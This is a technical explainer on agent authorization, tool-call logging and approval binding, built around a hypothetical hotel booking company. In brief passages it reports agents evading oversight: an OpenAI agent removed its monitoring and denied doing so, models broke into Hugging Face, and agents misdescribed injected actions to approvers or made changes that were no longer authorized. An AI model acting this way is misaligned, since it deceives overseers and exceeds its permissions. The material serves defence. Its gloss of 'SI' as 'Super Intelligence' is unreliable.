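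The Model Context Protocol recommends starting with a few low-risk permissions, or scopes, and adding others when the agent needs them. In "step-up" authorization, if a token lacks a required scope, the server refuses the call and returns the missing scope, and the client can then request a new token. The new request should also include the client's earlier scopes, so an agent that works all day under one login may gradually accumulate broad permissions. Starting each task with a new, narrow token prevents this buildup.

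The protocol's own rules can also lead to broad requests. If a server doesn't specify which scopes a client needs, the client should ask for every scope on the server's published list. The rationale in the guidance is that the user and the authorization server can then decide what to grant. In practice, the server's developer has to keep that list short.

### What is settled and what is still a draft

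Token exchange is an adopted IETF standard. The MCP rules are also in force, but they come from the protocol's own maintainers. WorkOS (2026), a company that sells login software, described the revision of 28 July 2026 as current in September. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) and the companion page *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) contain these rules:

| Rule | Strength |
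|---|---|
| Support authorization at all | optional |
| The client states which MCP server a token is for | required |
| The server rejects tokens issued for other services | required |
| The server never forwards the client's token | required |
| A proxy with one client ID gets consent for each program that registers through it | required |
| The client requests only the scopes it needs | recommended |
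| The authorization server issues short-lived tokens | recommended |

The required rules apply only to developers who choose to support authorization, and only to servers that agents reach over the web. A server that runs as a local program should take its credentials from its environment, where the booking company stored its static key.

The MCP rules aren't based on the token exchange standard and don't require an `act` field, so a company could follow all of them and still issue tokens that don't record a delegation from the manager to the agent. MCP also builds on two unfinished IETF drafts. One is OAuth 2.1, the version of OAuth that MCP requires, and the other describes how a program can identify itself with a web address.

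Several IETF drafts address the gap in delegation. Individuals can submit such drafts without IETF endorsement, and many expire without becoming standards. Dissanayaka and Senarath (2025) proposed in *OAuth 2.0 Extension* that a program should name the specific agent when it asks for the user's consent. Their draft expired in February 2026.

In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) argues that existing standards provide the `act` field but no consistent way to use it across token types or to record whether the actor is a person or an AI agent. The April version was set to expire on 1 November. In *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) combine several OAuth extensions to cover both evidence of the user's consent and delegation through several agents. That draft is from July and expires in January 2027. A company that builds on either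 draft now may have to change its tokens later.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues outlined a possible project and asked for comments in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization*. They asked basic questions, such as what counts as strong authentication for an agent, whether an agent's identity should last longer than one task, and how to issue and revoke its keys. Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference listing, reports more than 600 formal responses.

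NIST's NCCoE has published a summary of the comments and is still collecting more, according to its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. (SI stands for "Super Intelligence", the US government's new term for AI.) The comments will help the centre draft a project description. The proposed project would test commercially available technology and produce a practical guide, according to *Shaping the future of AI security*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells.

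In an August post on the agency's blog, NIST staff warned that many identity problems with agents "have plagued identity management systems for decades". *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed on the blog in October. In September, NIST (2026) also finalized guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from theft and misuse, but these apply to tokens in general. NIST has not yet issued a final standard for agent identity.

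### What narrow tokens cost

Someone has to define the permissions, write the rules for granting them and add the checks to the booking system. The refund token is useful only because the booking system checks its `hotel`, `invoice` and `max_amount` fields. If it checked only for the word "refund", the same token would work for any invoice at any hotel.

A company can make these changes in its own software but not in other companies' services. Many services still accept only static keys, and some that support OAuth offer just one scope for reading and one for writing. In a reply to NIST, the OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops login standards, describes a gap between the detailed control people expect for agents and what organisations have implemented.

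A broker can partly make up for this by holding a broad key and refusing every request that the current task doesn't need. But the service would still accept anything the key permits, so a flaw in the broker's rules would restore the agent's full access.

A broker also puts many secrets in one place, as Railway and Drift did. Kenney and colleagues cite an earlier case from June 2024, when Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and applications, detected unauthorized access to its store of customers' secrets and advised the affected customers to replace theirs. The authorization server is just as sensitive, since anyone who steals its signing key can write a token for any refund at any hotel. The broker and the authorization server both have to stay online. If the authorization server fails, the agents stop working a few minutes later, when their tokens expire.

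The booking company can most easily justify this effort for refunds and cancellations. For the reporting agent, a separate read-only key that the company replaces every month may be enough.

Even a correctly issued token doesn't prevent a wrong decision within its limits. Suppose a guest asks for a refund and attaches a forged letter in which the hotel appears to agree. The billing agent treats the letter as genuine and asks the manager for permission to refund 120 euros on invoice 88213. The manager approves without checking, and the authorization server issues a token for exactly that refund. The booking system finds every field correct and pays. To stop this refund, someone would have to check it against the hotel's own records before it is paid.

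## Tool calls that users and logs do not show

If the hotel disputes that refund a month later, someone has to find out what the billing agent did. The booking system's log lists the manager, the agent and the invoice. It has no entry for the forged letter, because the agent didn't send the booking system a request when it read the attachment. The harness may have recorded the agent reading the letter, or only the refund.

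A hidden tool call is a tool call, or an effect of one, that is missing from what the user sees, the log, or both. If a guest can't see that an agent wrongly cancelled their booking, they can't object while there is still time to restore it. Engineers can't work out why the cancellation happened, or how many other guests had the same problem, if it is missing from the log.

### Four places where a call disappears

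Sometimes the harness records every call but the interface collapses or omits some of them. Suppose a guest asks the support agent to move booking 4417, and the agent also cancels booking 4471, the guest's other stay. The chat window displays "Updated 2 bookings". The company's engineers can look up both calls, but the guest can't tell that one of the updates was a cancellation.

A script can hide calls from engineers too. The harness may log the reporting agent's occupancy script as one call, however many requests the script makes. If the harness saved the script, an engineer can see which functions the script might have called, but can't always tell which ones it called or with what values.

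A tool can also do more than its name suggests. `cancel_booking(4471)` looks like a single action, but the booking system might free the room, refund the deposit and email the guest. If the tool returns only "cancelled", the model receives no information about the refund and can't report it.

Finally, an agent may hand part of a task to a sub-agent, which works separately and returns a summary. Suppose the support agent asks the billing agent for a refund of 120 euros. The billing agent refunds the wrong invoice, notices, reverses the payment, refunds the right invoice and replies "Refund of 120 euros issued." The support agent's model receives only that sentence, so it can't warn anyone that the money briefly went to another customer's card.

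| Where the call disappears | Who can't see it | Where a record may still exist |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | the user | the harness's log |
| Script | the user, and engineers reading the harness's log | the booking system's log |
| Effects inside a tool | the user, those engineers and the model | the systems that the tool changed |
| Sub-agent | the user and the first agent's model | the sub-agent's own log |

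### The dispute over "Read 3 files"

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to list the name of each file it read. In early 2026 Anthropic changed the default display to a count, such as "Read 3 files", and many users complained.

Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, replied on the forum Hacker News that when Claude Code first came out, the model could work alone for less than 30 seconds before going wrong. The newer Opus 4.6 often ran for minutes, hours or even days. Longer runs produce more tool calls, and the output can overwhelm a user looking for the few that matter. Anthropic's staff had used the new display for over a month before its release. Cherny wrote that most users preferred it, but gave no figures.

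The users who objected mostly wanted to catch mistakes early. One of them, a chief technology officer, pointed out that files containing the word "payment" may belong to unrelated parts of a company's software. A glance at the first few file names was enough to check that the agent had started in the right place. Another user asked what anyone could do with the *number* of files.

Showing everything didn't suit these users either, because it buried the file names in other output. One person who replied to Boris Cherny uses a screen reader, which speaks text aloud in order, so they can't skim. For this user, the choice had become "no information" or "all information".

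Anthropic then changed its "verbose" setting to restore the file names, and put the model's thinking and the output of sub-agents behind a keyboard shortcut. Cherny later agreed that the team should probably have renamed the setting. One user had scripts that saved the old verbose output as a log, and now expected to have to recreate it. Display output is unreliable as a log because the developer may change it to make the screen easier to read.

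The people who commented on the change chose to do so, so their number is weak evidence of how many users it hurt. But showing only a count of tool calls does seem the worst option, because it takes up a line without helping the user judge anything. The booking company could list every change separately and collapse only the lookups. A guest would then read "Moved booking 4417 to 12 June" and "Cancelled booking 4471". A hotel manager who asked for a report could expand the lookups to check which months the agent had read.

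Details hidden from the screen can still be logged. Claude Code can send data about its work, including the names of the tools it calls, to a separate monitoring system, according to documentation from Honeycomb, which runs one. But a display setting can also affect what is stored. In another reply, Cherny described a setting that hides the model's thinking as a change only to the interface, but added that transcripts stored on the user's computer would then lack the raw thinking too.

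Details of tool calls can also disappear by accident. A user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, complained in *In 2.3 the "Read" tool calls are missing filename in chat* that the new version no longer showed which files the agent read. The user also had random read errors and went back to version 2.2, so the missing filenames were probably a bug, not a design decision.

### The agent's own account

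An agent's summary of what it did is often accurate and easier to read than a log. But the model generates the summary like any other text, and nothing forces it to match the calls that the harness ran.

Some gaps in the model's summary of its work are unavoidable. The model can't report an effect that a tool didn't return, a call inside a script that printed nothing, or a step that a sub-agent left out of its report. In a long task, the harness may also have condensed the early steps to fit the context window, so the model no longer has the details when it writes its summary. A planted instruction that can change what the agent does can also change what it reports.

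An agent's account of its actions can also be plainly false. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent removed a monitoring component from a program and then denied it to the user. One incident can't show how often agents do this. Such a denial would mislead an investigator whether it came from an error or from something worse.

The harness can build the list of changes from its own record, rather than relying on the model, and display it below the model's message. If the model writes "I've moved your booking" and the list also contains a cancellation, the guest can see that the message left it out.

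The agent's explanation is still worth keeping. A log might show that the billing agent opened a letter and then requested a refund, but not that the model took the letter as the hotel's consent. The company should store the explanation in a separate field labelled as the model's text, so that nobody later mistakes it for a record of events.

### The record of one refund

A usable trace needs these fields for every call:

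| Field | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Call and parent identifiers | which earlier call led to this one |
| User and agent | who asked, and which agent acted |
| Tool and version | which code ran |
| Arguments | what the agent requested |
| Result | what the tool returned |
| Effect | what changed, and in which system |
| Approval reference | which decision permitted the action |
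| Time | the order of events |

Suppose the manager of hotel 17 asks the support agent for a refund of 120 euros on invoice 88213. The support agent passes the request to the billing agent, which calls the refund tool, which in turn calls the company that handles card payments. Each call is nested inside the one before it:

```
trace tr-7d1    user manager@hotel17.example    2027-06-01

call c1         parent: none
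  agent         support-agent 3.2
  tool          ask_billing 1.4
  arguments     "Refund 120 euros on invoice 88213"
  result        "Refund issued"
  effect        none of its own
  approval      not required
  time          14:02:08 to 14:02:14

call c2         parent: c1
  agent         billing-agent 2.0
  tool          issue_refund 2.1
  arguments     invoice=88213, amount=12000
  result        status=paid, refund=rf-3391
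  effect        invoice 88213: refunded 0 -> 12000
  approval      ap-551
  time          14:02:10 to 14:02:13

call c3         parent: c2
  agent         none (issue_refund made this call)
  tool          card_payout 5.0
  arguments     card=[removed], amount=12000
  result        status=accepted, payout=po-7718
  effect        120.00 euros sent to the guest's card
  approval      ap-551
  time          14:02:11 to 14:02:12
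```

From `c1` alone, an engineer would know only that the billing agent had reported a refund. `c2` adds the exact amount and the approval, and `c3` confirms that the money left. If the payment company had responded slowly and `issue_refund` had retried, the trace would contain a fourth call, also with `c2` as its parent. The guest might then have received 240 euros, but the result of `c2` would still be "paid".

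The log needs separate fields for the result a tool returns and the effect it has, because the two can differ. A payment tool may return a timeout after the money has gone. The company should record the effect by checking the system that changed, for instance by reading the invoice again after a refund. This is impossible for some tools, since an email service can confirm that it accepted a message but not that the guest read it.

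The tool's version matters when its behaviour changes. If version 2.0 of `issue_refund` took amounts in euros and version 2.1 takes them in cents, `amount=12000` could mean 12,000 euros or 120 euros.

The harness should copy the user's and the agent's identities from the verified tokens, because names in the model's text might be wrong. It should also write each log entry before it sends the call and complete the entry afterwards. Otherwise, a crash just after the call is sent could leave a paid refund with no record.

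Parent identifiers close the gaps that scripts, tools and sub-agents leave in the log, but only if every program passes them on. The support agent's harness sends `c1` with the request to the billing agent. The billing agent's harness sends `c2` to the refund tool, which attaches `c2` to its own payment request. For a script, a program outside the sandbox can log each function call and record the call that started the script as the parent.

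### How much OpenTelemetry covers

The booking company can base its format on OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for the records programs produce about their own work. Its basic record is the span, which covers one operation, has a start and an end time, and can identify a parent span. The refund above would be three spans.

The project's conventions for generative AI give fields standard names, so that one company's monitoring software can read the records of another company's agent. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* describes the span for a tool call, and OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds details of the agent:

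| Field in the refund record | In OpenTelemetry's conventions |
|---|---|
| Call and parent identifiers | yes |
| Agent | identifier, name and version, where available |
| User | no field in the tool-call span |
| Tool | name, but not version |
| Arguments and result | only if the developer turns them on |
| Effect | no field |
| Approval reference | no field |
| Time | yes |

OpenTelemetry has since replaced the pages these fields come from with a link to a separate repository (*Moved*). According to Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026), the project made the move in June 2026. On 21 August, the new repository was still labelled "Development" and had no official release. A company that adopts the conventions now should record which version it uses, because the field names may change.

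TinyFish argues that the conventions suit a developer better than an auditor. A developer can use the agent's identifier and version to see which software ran, but an auditor also wants to know who authorized the agent, under what limits, and whether it stayed within them. The booking company can add its own fields for the user, the tool version, the effect and the approval alongside the standard ones.

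Adopting the format isn't enough to make a call visible, because some program still has to write the span. Wang, whose employer TrueFoundry sells a gateway for AI traffic, acknowledges that a gateway can record only what passes through it. The harness therefore has to record tools that run locally and calls that take another route.

The MCP conventions help more with calls inside tools. They describe how the agent's side passes the trace identifier to the MCP server, which can then attach its own spans to the same trace. Both sides have to support this, and Wang warns that not every MCP implementation does.

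### Secrets, personal data and volume

OpenTelemetry marks tool-call arguments and results as possibly sensitive and leaves them out by default. When they are recorded, a support agent's trace can contain guests' names, addresses and travel dates, or a key that a script printed. OpenTelemetry also advises against recording prompts and model outputs by default, because they are often large, expensive to store and subject to privacy rules.

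The default also has a drawback: a log of tool names without arguments doesn't show whether a refund was for 12 euros or 12,000. For systems in real use, OpenTelemetry recommends storing prompts and outputs separately, with their own access rules, and putting only a reference in the span. The booking company can do the same with arguments and results.

It can also redact entries, which means removing or replacing sensitive values:

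```
before   guest="Ana Ruiz"  key=bk_live_9f27c1...  invoice=88213
after    guest=g-20417     key=[removed]          invoice=88213
```

The harness should remove secrets before it stores a log entry, because a secret that reaches the log may also reach the backups. Searching for text that looks like a key will miss unusual formats, so it is safer to list the fields to keep and drop everything else. Free text is the hardest to filter because an email from a guest, for example, can contain almost anything. The company may prefer to store emails separately and delete them sooner.

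The reference `g-20417` points to a row in a separate table of guests. Investigators with access to that table can look up the name. If the guest asks for deletion, the company can delete the row without changing the trace. But redaction can remove too much. Without the invoice number, for example, nobody could use the record to settle the hotel's complaint.

Different people can then see different parts of the same trace. A guest would see changes to their own bookings. The manager of hotel 17 would see every change at that hotel and which agent made it. Engineers would see tool names, times and errors, and open the stored content only to investigate a fault. An auditor could read everything, and the system would record each time they did.

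Agents can also produce more log entries than anyone will read. If the company's agents handle 1,000 tasks a day with 30 calls each, they produce 30,000 entries a day. OpenTelemetry has already had to adjust its conventions for this volume. According to Greptime (2026), a database company, an earlier version created a separate event for every message, and long conversations produced so many events that engineers struggled to search and connect them.

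Asking users to approve every call wouldn't solve the problem, since a single coding task can trigger dozens of prompts, as Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, point out. Software can instead search the trace for combinations that should never occur:

- a refund without an approval reference
- a call about hotel 52 in a task that began at hotel 17
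- a request in the booking system's log with no matching call in the trace

The last of these checks can reveal a stolen key, because a thief's requests don't go through the harness. If the tools are narrow and the logging is complete, any request without a match needs an explanation.

Somebody also has to respond to the alerts. OpenAI failed to act on several warning signs before its models broke into Hugging Face's systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A company that can investigate ten alerts a day would do better with a few reliable checks than with hundreds of alerts.

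### Logs that the agent cannot alter

A trace is weak evidence if the agent could have edited it. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) describes an agent that diagnoses faults in a fleet of electric vehicles and sends a structured record of every interaction to an audit trail that nobody can change, so engineers can later replay what happened. The paper proposes this design without testing it, but its parts are ordinary.

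The first requirement is to keep the log away from the agent. The harness can send its entries to a log service on another machine, using an account that can add entries but not change or delete them. The agent's tools and sandbox should have no credential for that service. The agent also shouldn't be able to edit the harness's code or settings, since it could then stop entries from being written. This rules out giving the agent an unrestricted shell on the harness's machine.

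People with access to the log service could still alter entries. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and even a small change to the text gives a different fingerprint. For each new entry *r*ᵢ, the log service calculates

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *r*ᵢ),

where *H* is the hash function and *h*ᵢ₋₁ is the fingerprint of the entry before. If someone later changes the amount in `c2`, its fingerprint no longer matches, and neither does any fingerprint after it. An administrator who controls the whole service could recalculate them all. To prevent this, the company can send the latest fingerprint every hour to an outside system that the administrator can't change.

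A hash chain protects only the calls that were recorded. If the harness never recorded a call, the chain will still look intact, so the company also has to compare the trace with the booking system's log. A permanent log can also conflict with a guest's right to have personal data deleted. The separate table of guests avoids most of this conflict, because the chain covers the ID `g-20417` rather than the guest's name.

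The company also has to decide what the agents can do when the log service is down. If they keep working as usual, refunds they issue may go unrecorded. The harness could block refunds and cancellations until the service returns, but allow lookups and save their log entries locally. Guests would then wait longer for their money whenever the log service failed.

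## Separating a proposed action from its execution

A company can hold back a refund only if its software can pause between the model's request and the payment. The booking company's original harness can't do this. When the billing agent's model outputs a call to refund 120 euros on invoice 88213, the harness pays the refund with no step in between.

### "Ask first"

Often the only barrier is an instruction to the agent, such as "Always ask the manager before issuing a refund." If the model doesn't ask, or mistakes a line in a guest's email for the manager's approval, the refund still goes through.

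Asking for confirmation helps only if the right person answers. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) describes a case from a two-week exercise in which researchers attacked working agents. An agent asked for confirmation twice before a destructive reset. Both confirmations came from the person who had requested the reset, who wasn't the agent's owner.

IBM suggests adding a confirmation argument to dangerous tools, as in `delete_records(ids, confirm=True)`. This may prevent a careless call, but the model fills in every argument, so it can set `confirm=True` without anyone's approval. IBM also recommends human approval for high-risk operations, which is a much stronger safeguard if the person's answer reaches the harness or gateway directly, without passing through the model.

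### A proposal, a rule and an executor

The alternative divides the refund among three programs. The billing agent can only call `propose_refund(id, amount)`, which stores a record and pays nothing:

```
proposal     rp-207
action       refund
invoice      88213
amount       12000 cents
pay to       the card that paid the invoice
based on     booking 4417, version 7
proposed     10:00, billing-agent, for manager@hotel17.example
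status       waiting
```

The model supplies only the invoice number and the amount. The tool's code reads the rest from the booking system and the verified tokens, so the model can't get the card or the hotel wrong.

A small program then applies fixed rules to the proposal, from top to bottom, and stops at the first one that fits:

```
refuse   if the invoice belongs to another hotel
refuse   if this and earlier refunds exceed the amount paid
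allow    if the amount is at most 2000 cents and the hotel
         has had fewer than 5 refunds today
ask      in every other case
```

The order matters because a 15-euro refund on another hotel's invoice would pass if the "allow" rule came first. Huang and Zhou (2026) recommend the same order in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, with a person deciding only what the rules have neither refused nor allowed. If the rules can't be applied, for example because the program can't read the invoice, it should refuse or ask, which engineers call failing closed. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification has four outcomes, "allow", "warn", "deny" and "escalate", which the software around the agent has to apply.

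For 120 euros, the answer is "ask". Once the manager approves, a third program, the executor, loads the stored proposal, pays the refund and records the result. It is the only program with a credential for refunds. The billing agent's credential now permits only reading invoices and storing proposals. If an attacker took over the agent through an injected instruction or stole its key, they could still read invoices and obtain refunds of up to 20 euros, at most five a day for each hotel. Any larger refund would need a person's approval.

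The executor contains no language model, so it can't follow instructions in a guest's email. "Executor" often means something else in writing about agents. In the "plan-and-execute" design that Huang and Zhou describe, one agent divides a task into parts and other agents carry them out. This can organise the work well, but it adds no barrier if those agents run whatever they receive.

The executor can still become a confused deputy, because it can refund invoices at all 200 hotels and acts for agents that can't. It therefore has to take the requester's identity from a verified token. It can also request the five-minute, single-refund token itself, so that the billing agent's harness never holds one.

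IBM's advice on agent design gives another reason for the division, which is that models approximate a procedure and don't execute it exactly. IBM therefore recommends leaving judgment and ambiguous requests to the agent, and moving approvals, fixed sequences and rollback to ordinary workflow software.

### Two older versions of the idea

Databases have long separated preparing a change from making it final. A program starts a transaction, makes several changes, and then either commits them all or rolls them all back. Other users normally don't see the changes before the commit. But the same program usually decides on the changes and commits them, so nobody reviews them. A transaction also can't undo a sent email or a card payment. If the executor kept a transaction open for ten minutes while the manager decided, other programs might have to wait to change the same booking. It is better to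 store the proposal as an ordinary record and use a short transaction when paying the refund.

Terraform is a closer match. Engineers use this program to create and change servers, networks and databases from written descriptions. It has two commands:

```
terraform plan -out=change.tfplan
terraform apply change.tfplan
```

`terraform plan` compares the description of the infrastructure with what exists, lists everything that Terraform would create, change or destroy, and can save the list. `terraform apply` carries out the saved list. An engineer can read the list between the two steps, and a company can let only the system that runs `apply` hold the credential for making changes.

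`apply` rejects a saved plan as stale if another Terraform run has changed the recorded infrastructure since the plan was made. But it compares only Terraform's own records, so it may miss a change someone made directly on the cloud provider's website. Running `apply` without a saved plan creates a new one, which may differ from the one the engineer read.

### Tying the approval to one exact action

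An approval recorded only as "refund approved" could cover any refund. Binding an approval to a specific action is a technical guarantee that the executed action is the approved one. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) lists 17 fixed security advisories from three agent products in which an approval did not cover, or no longer covered, the action the product carried out.

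It starts by putting the action into a standard form. These two lines mean the same to a program:

```
{"invoice": 88213, "amount": 12000}
{"amount":12000,"invoice":88213}
```

A hash function would give them different fingerprints, because the characters differ. A published standard, RFC 8785, removes the spaces and sorts the fields, which turns both into the second line. The way a program writes numbers can also change the fingerprint. Kodathala and colleagues tested a Microsoft design that wrote decimal numbers in the style of the programming language Python, and found that three of five sample numbers would have had a different fingerprint in a program that followed the standard. The mismatch would block a valid approval, not let a false one through. The booking company avoids the problem by storing amounts as whole cents.

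The software then computes the fingerprint of the whole proposal *p*,

*h* = *H*(*p*),

and the manager approves *h*. Before paying, the executor computes *H*(*p*) again from the stored proposal and compares the two. If anything has changed the amount from 12,000 cents to 120,000, they no longer match and the executor refuses. A field that isn't in *p* has no such protection, so *p* must include the card, the currency and the proposal's number as well as the invoice and the amount.

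The approval must also expire, perhaps after an hour, and work only once. The executor has to check that the approval is unused and mark it as used in a single database step. Otherwise two copies of the executor could both find it unused and both pay.

If the executor runs only stored proposals and nobody can edit them, the proposal's number would identify the action as well as a hash would. The hash matters when the proposal passes through other programs or when someone might alter the store. If the manager's device signed the hash, an outsider can also use it to check later what the manager approved. The IETF draft *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026) describes a signed receipt of this kind that would be valid outside the company that runs the agent.

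European payment law already applies this principle. Kodathala and colleagues explain that rules from 2018 require the code a customer uses to authorize a remote payment to be linked to the amount and the payee. The customer must see both, and changing either invalidates the code.

### Showing the approver the real action

Binding doesn't help if the agent's question to the manager misdescribes the proposal. Suppose the agent asks "Refund 120 euros to Ana Ruiz?" but its proposal names a different guest's invoice. The fingerprint matches the proposal, but the manager has approved a refund that the question didn't describe.

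Kodathala and colleagues built a system called ASU (Agent Step-Up) to deal with both problems. It works as follows:

1. The agent sends a tool call to a gateway on a separate machine. The gateway puts the call into standard form and computes its hash.
2. A written policy returns allow, deny or challenge. For a challenge, the gateway stores the call and gives the agent only a reference number.
3. The user opens a page on their phone. The gateway generates its text from the stored call and lists every recipient in the title. The agent's explanation appears, if at all, in a separate box marked as untrusted.
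4. The phone signs the hash with a passkey, a secret key that stays on the device.
5. The agent sends the reference number again. The gateway marks the approval as used and runs the stored call. If the agent sends different arguments this time, nothing runs.

The researchers switched parts off and ran 27,108 scripted trials to find out what each part contributes. They also replayed 609 pairs of tasks, one ordinary and one injected, from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. In these, the agent claimed to be doing the ordinary task. The approvers were programs following simple rules.

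| Situation | Attacks that succeeded without the protection | With ASU |
|---|---|---|
| Someone changes or reuses an action after approval | 100% (approval not tied to the action) | 0% |
| The agent describes its action falsely, and the approver compares what is shown with the task | 54% (agent writes the text) | 3% |
| The agent describes its action falsely, and the approver believes the agent | 54% (agent writes the text) | 54%, or 5% without the agent's explanation |

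The researchers acknowledge that the result in the first row follows almost automatically from the design. The second depends on an approver who compares every detail correctly, which they regard as an upper limit that no person would reach. The remaining 3% were actions that the policy allowed without approval.

They also gave 23 harmful and 11 harmless requests to 15 language models acting as approvers, since some companies now let a model approve routine actions. The models refused 30% of the harmful requests when they read the agent's own description and 98% when they read the gateway's text. In one test, the agent addressed an email to an extra recipient and left that out of its description. All 15 models approved the request based on that description, and all 15 refused it when the gateway's text listed both recipients.

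The fuller text also led the models to refuse 16% of the harmless requests, compared with none before. Most of these refusals came from a flaw in the test, whose message bodies contained dummy text such as "report placeholder". Without the refusals that mentioned this text, the rate would have been about 2%. But real messages can also contain something that looks odd to an approver, so some harmless requests may still be refused in practice.

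Showing the text on a phone made no measurable difference compared with showing it on the agent's own machine. No test involved an attacker who controlled that machine's screen, which is the case where a separate device should help. The study had no human participants, so it did not measure how well people judge proposals. Preparing a request took about 3.5 milliseconds and verifying the approval took about the same, not counting network delay or the approver's time.

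### A refund that was right at 10:00

A guest at hotel 17 has paid for three nights. They cancel one, and the billing agent proposes to refund its price.

| Time | What happens | Booking 4417 |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The agent proposes a refund of 120 euros | version 7, two nights |
| 10:05 | The guest phones the hotel, and the front desk restores the third night | version 8, three nights |
| 10:10 | The manager approves the proposal | version 8, three nights |

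The proposal was correct when the agent stored it, the manager read an accurate description of it, and its hash hasn't changed. But if the executor checks only the approval, it refunds the guest 120 euros for a night they are going to use.

The executor therefore has to check the booking again. The proposal contains the version that it was based on, so the executor can run this in the booking database:

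```
BEGIN;

UPDATE bookings SET refund_pending = true
  WHERE id = 4417 AND version = 7;

UPDATE approvals SET used = true
  WHERE proposal = 'rp-207' AND used = false
    AND expires > now();

COMMIT;
```

Each `UPDATE` must change exactly one row. If either changes none, the executor rolls back and doesn't pay. Here the booking is at version 8, so the first `UPDATE` matches no rows and the proposal goes back to the agent.

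The executor has to check the booking and mark it in one step. If it used separate commands, the front desk could restore the night after the check but before the mark. While the `refund_pending` mark is set, the booking system refuses changes to the booking, so it can't change between the database update and the payment company's refund.

Programmers call this kind of error a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, and it is much older than language models. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, were the first to study it in agents. They found that 56 of 66 simulated office tasks could go wrong if something changed between two tool calls. Combining two calls into one reduced the gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07. That helps when software does both steps, but it can't shorten the ten minutes a manager takes to approve an action. In July 2026, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research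 for AI Coding Agents* (2026) counted only two papers on the problem.

#### Why the agent can't do the checking

Santos-Grueiro tested whether agents notice such changes themselves. Five models worked on 18 tasks with instructions that permitted a change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. Circumstances changed partway through. In 14 cases the agent could have discovered this with its own reading tools, but GPT-5.6 Sol still made the unauthorized change in 8 of them, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 9 and Gemma 4 31B in 13.

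Telling the agents about the change greatly reduced their unauthorized actions. Across all 36 runs with a change, GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 25 to 1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5's from 30 to 0. Gemma still took 10, down from 34. So a company should notify its agents, but it can't rely on the notice arriving in time.

Even a very careful model can't stop an outdated action if it gets no turn between approval and execution. This happens in LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents, which pauses for a person's approval and then runs the approved call without rechecking the approval or the outside state. Santos-Grueiro altered one or the other during the pause in 23 runs. LangChain made all 28 pending changes, although none was still authorized. With a check added just before each tool ran, none of the 28 went through.

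An agent can also invalidate one of its own approvals by making another approved change first. In another test, each of the five models requested two changes to the same ticket at once, and a person approved both based on version 7 of the ticket. The first change updated the ticket to version 8. LangChain still made the second change, while the protected setup blocked it.

The approval also needs to be checked again before execution, because the manager may have withdrawn it. In a test with coding agents, checking only the software version let through all 12 releases whose approval the owner had just revoked, while a check that included the approval stopped them all. In 11 of those 12 cases, the agent then published to a test environment for which it had separate permission, as instructed.

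Such checks can be too strict. If any edit to booking 4417 produces a new version, a corrected phone number at 10:05 would block a valid refund. Santos-Grueiro's checks refused several valid changes because someone had edited a field that the agent had never read. The booking company could instead compare only the facts that affect the refund, which are the nights booked, the price and the amount already refunded. A refusal also doesn't have to end the task. After the 20 refused LangChain runs that used the four larger models, the agents reread the ticket and made 19 authorized changes and no unauthorized ones.

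### When the payment company doesn't answer

Suppose the booking hasn't changed and the executor sends the refund, but the connection breaks before a reply arrives. The refund may or may not have gone through. If the executor tries again, the guest may be refunded twice and receive 240 euros. IBM's *Tooling & scalability considerations* reports that early agents caused double charges by repeating payment calls that seemed to have failed, though it gives no source.

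The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a unique string that the executor sends with the request. The payment company stores the key with the result. If the same key arrives again, the company returns the stored result instead of paying a second time. The proposal's number, `rp-207`, can serve as the key. The model shouldn't supply the key, because it might generate a new one for each attempt.

A gap still remains if the billing agent sees an error and stores a new proposal for the same refund. The new proposal has a new number and therefore a new key, so the payment company would treat it as a separate refund. *AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) closes this gap by treating every attempt as a claim on one approval. While the result is unknown, the approval counts as used and nobody can issue a replacement. It can be used again only after the provider has confirmed that nothing happened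 and has blocked the first request from arriving late.

They tried this with the test version of Stripe, a payment company. In each of 30 runs, they cancelled a first payment, confirmed that Stripe rejected a later attempt to complete it, and then made exactly one replacement. Their other 210 Stripe trials also ended as predicted. But the method needs a provider that can permanently cancel a request and report its final state. Otherwise, the refund has to wait until a person finds out what happened.

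### Which actions need the split

Approving everything in advance would make the agents much less useful. In the strictest version of Tong and colleagues' system, which permits only an exact list of approved actions, agents completed 35 to 44 percentage points fewer legitimate tasks. Huang and Zhou suggest sorting actions by whether the company can undo them and how much harm they could do. For the booking company, that might give:

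| Action | Can the company undo it? | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Look up a booking | nothing to undo | allow |
| Change a booking's dates | usually, while the old room is free | allow, and show the guest |
| Email one guest a standard confirmation | no, but the harm is small | allow |
| Email every guest of a hotel | no | ask |
| Refund up to 20 euros | rarely | allow, up to five a day |
| Refund more than 20 euros | rarely | ask |
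| Delete a hotel's records | only from a backup | refuse |

IBM's advice on agent design adds a middle level, in which the agent acts alone but a person is notified. This level suits changes the company can easily reverse if someone objects within the hour.

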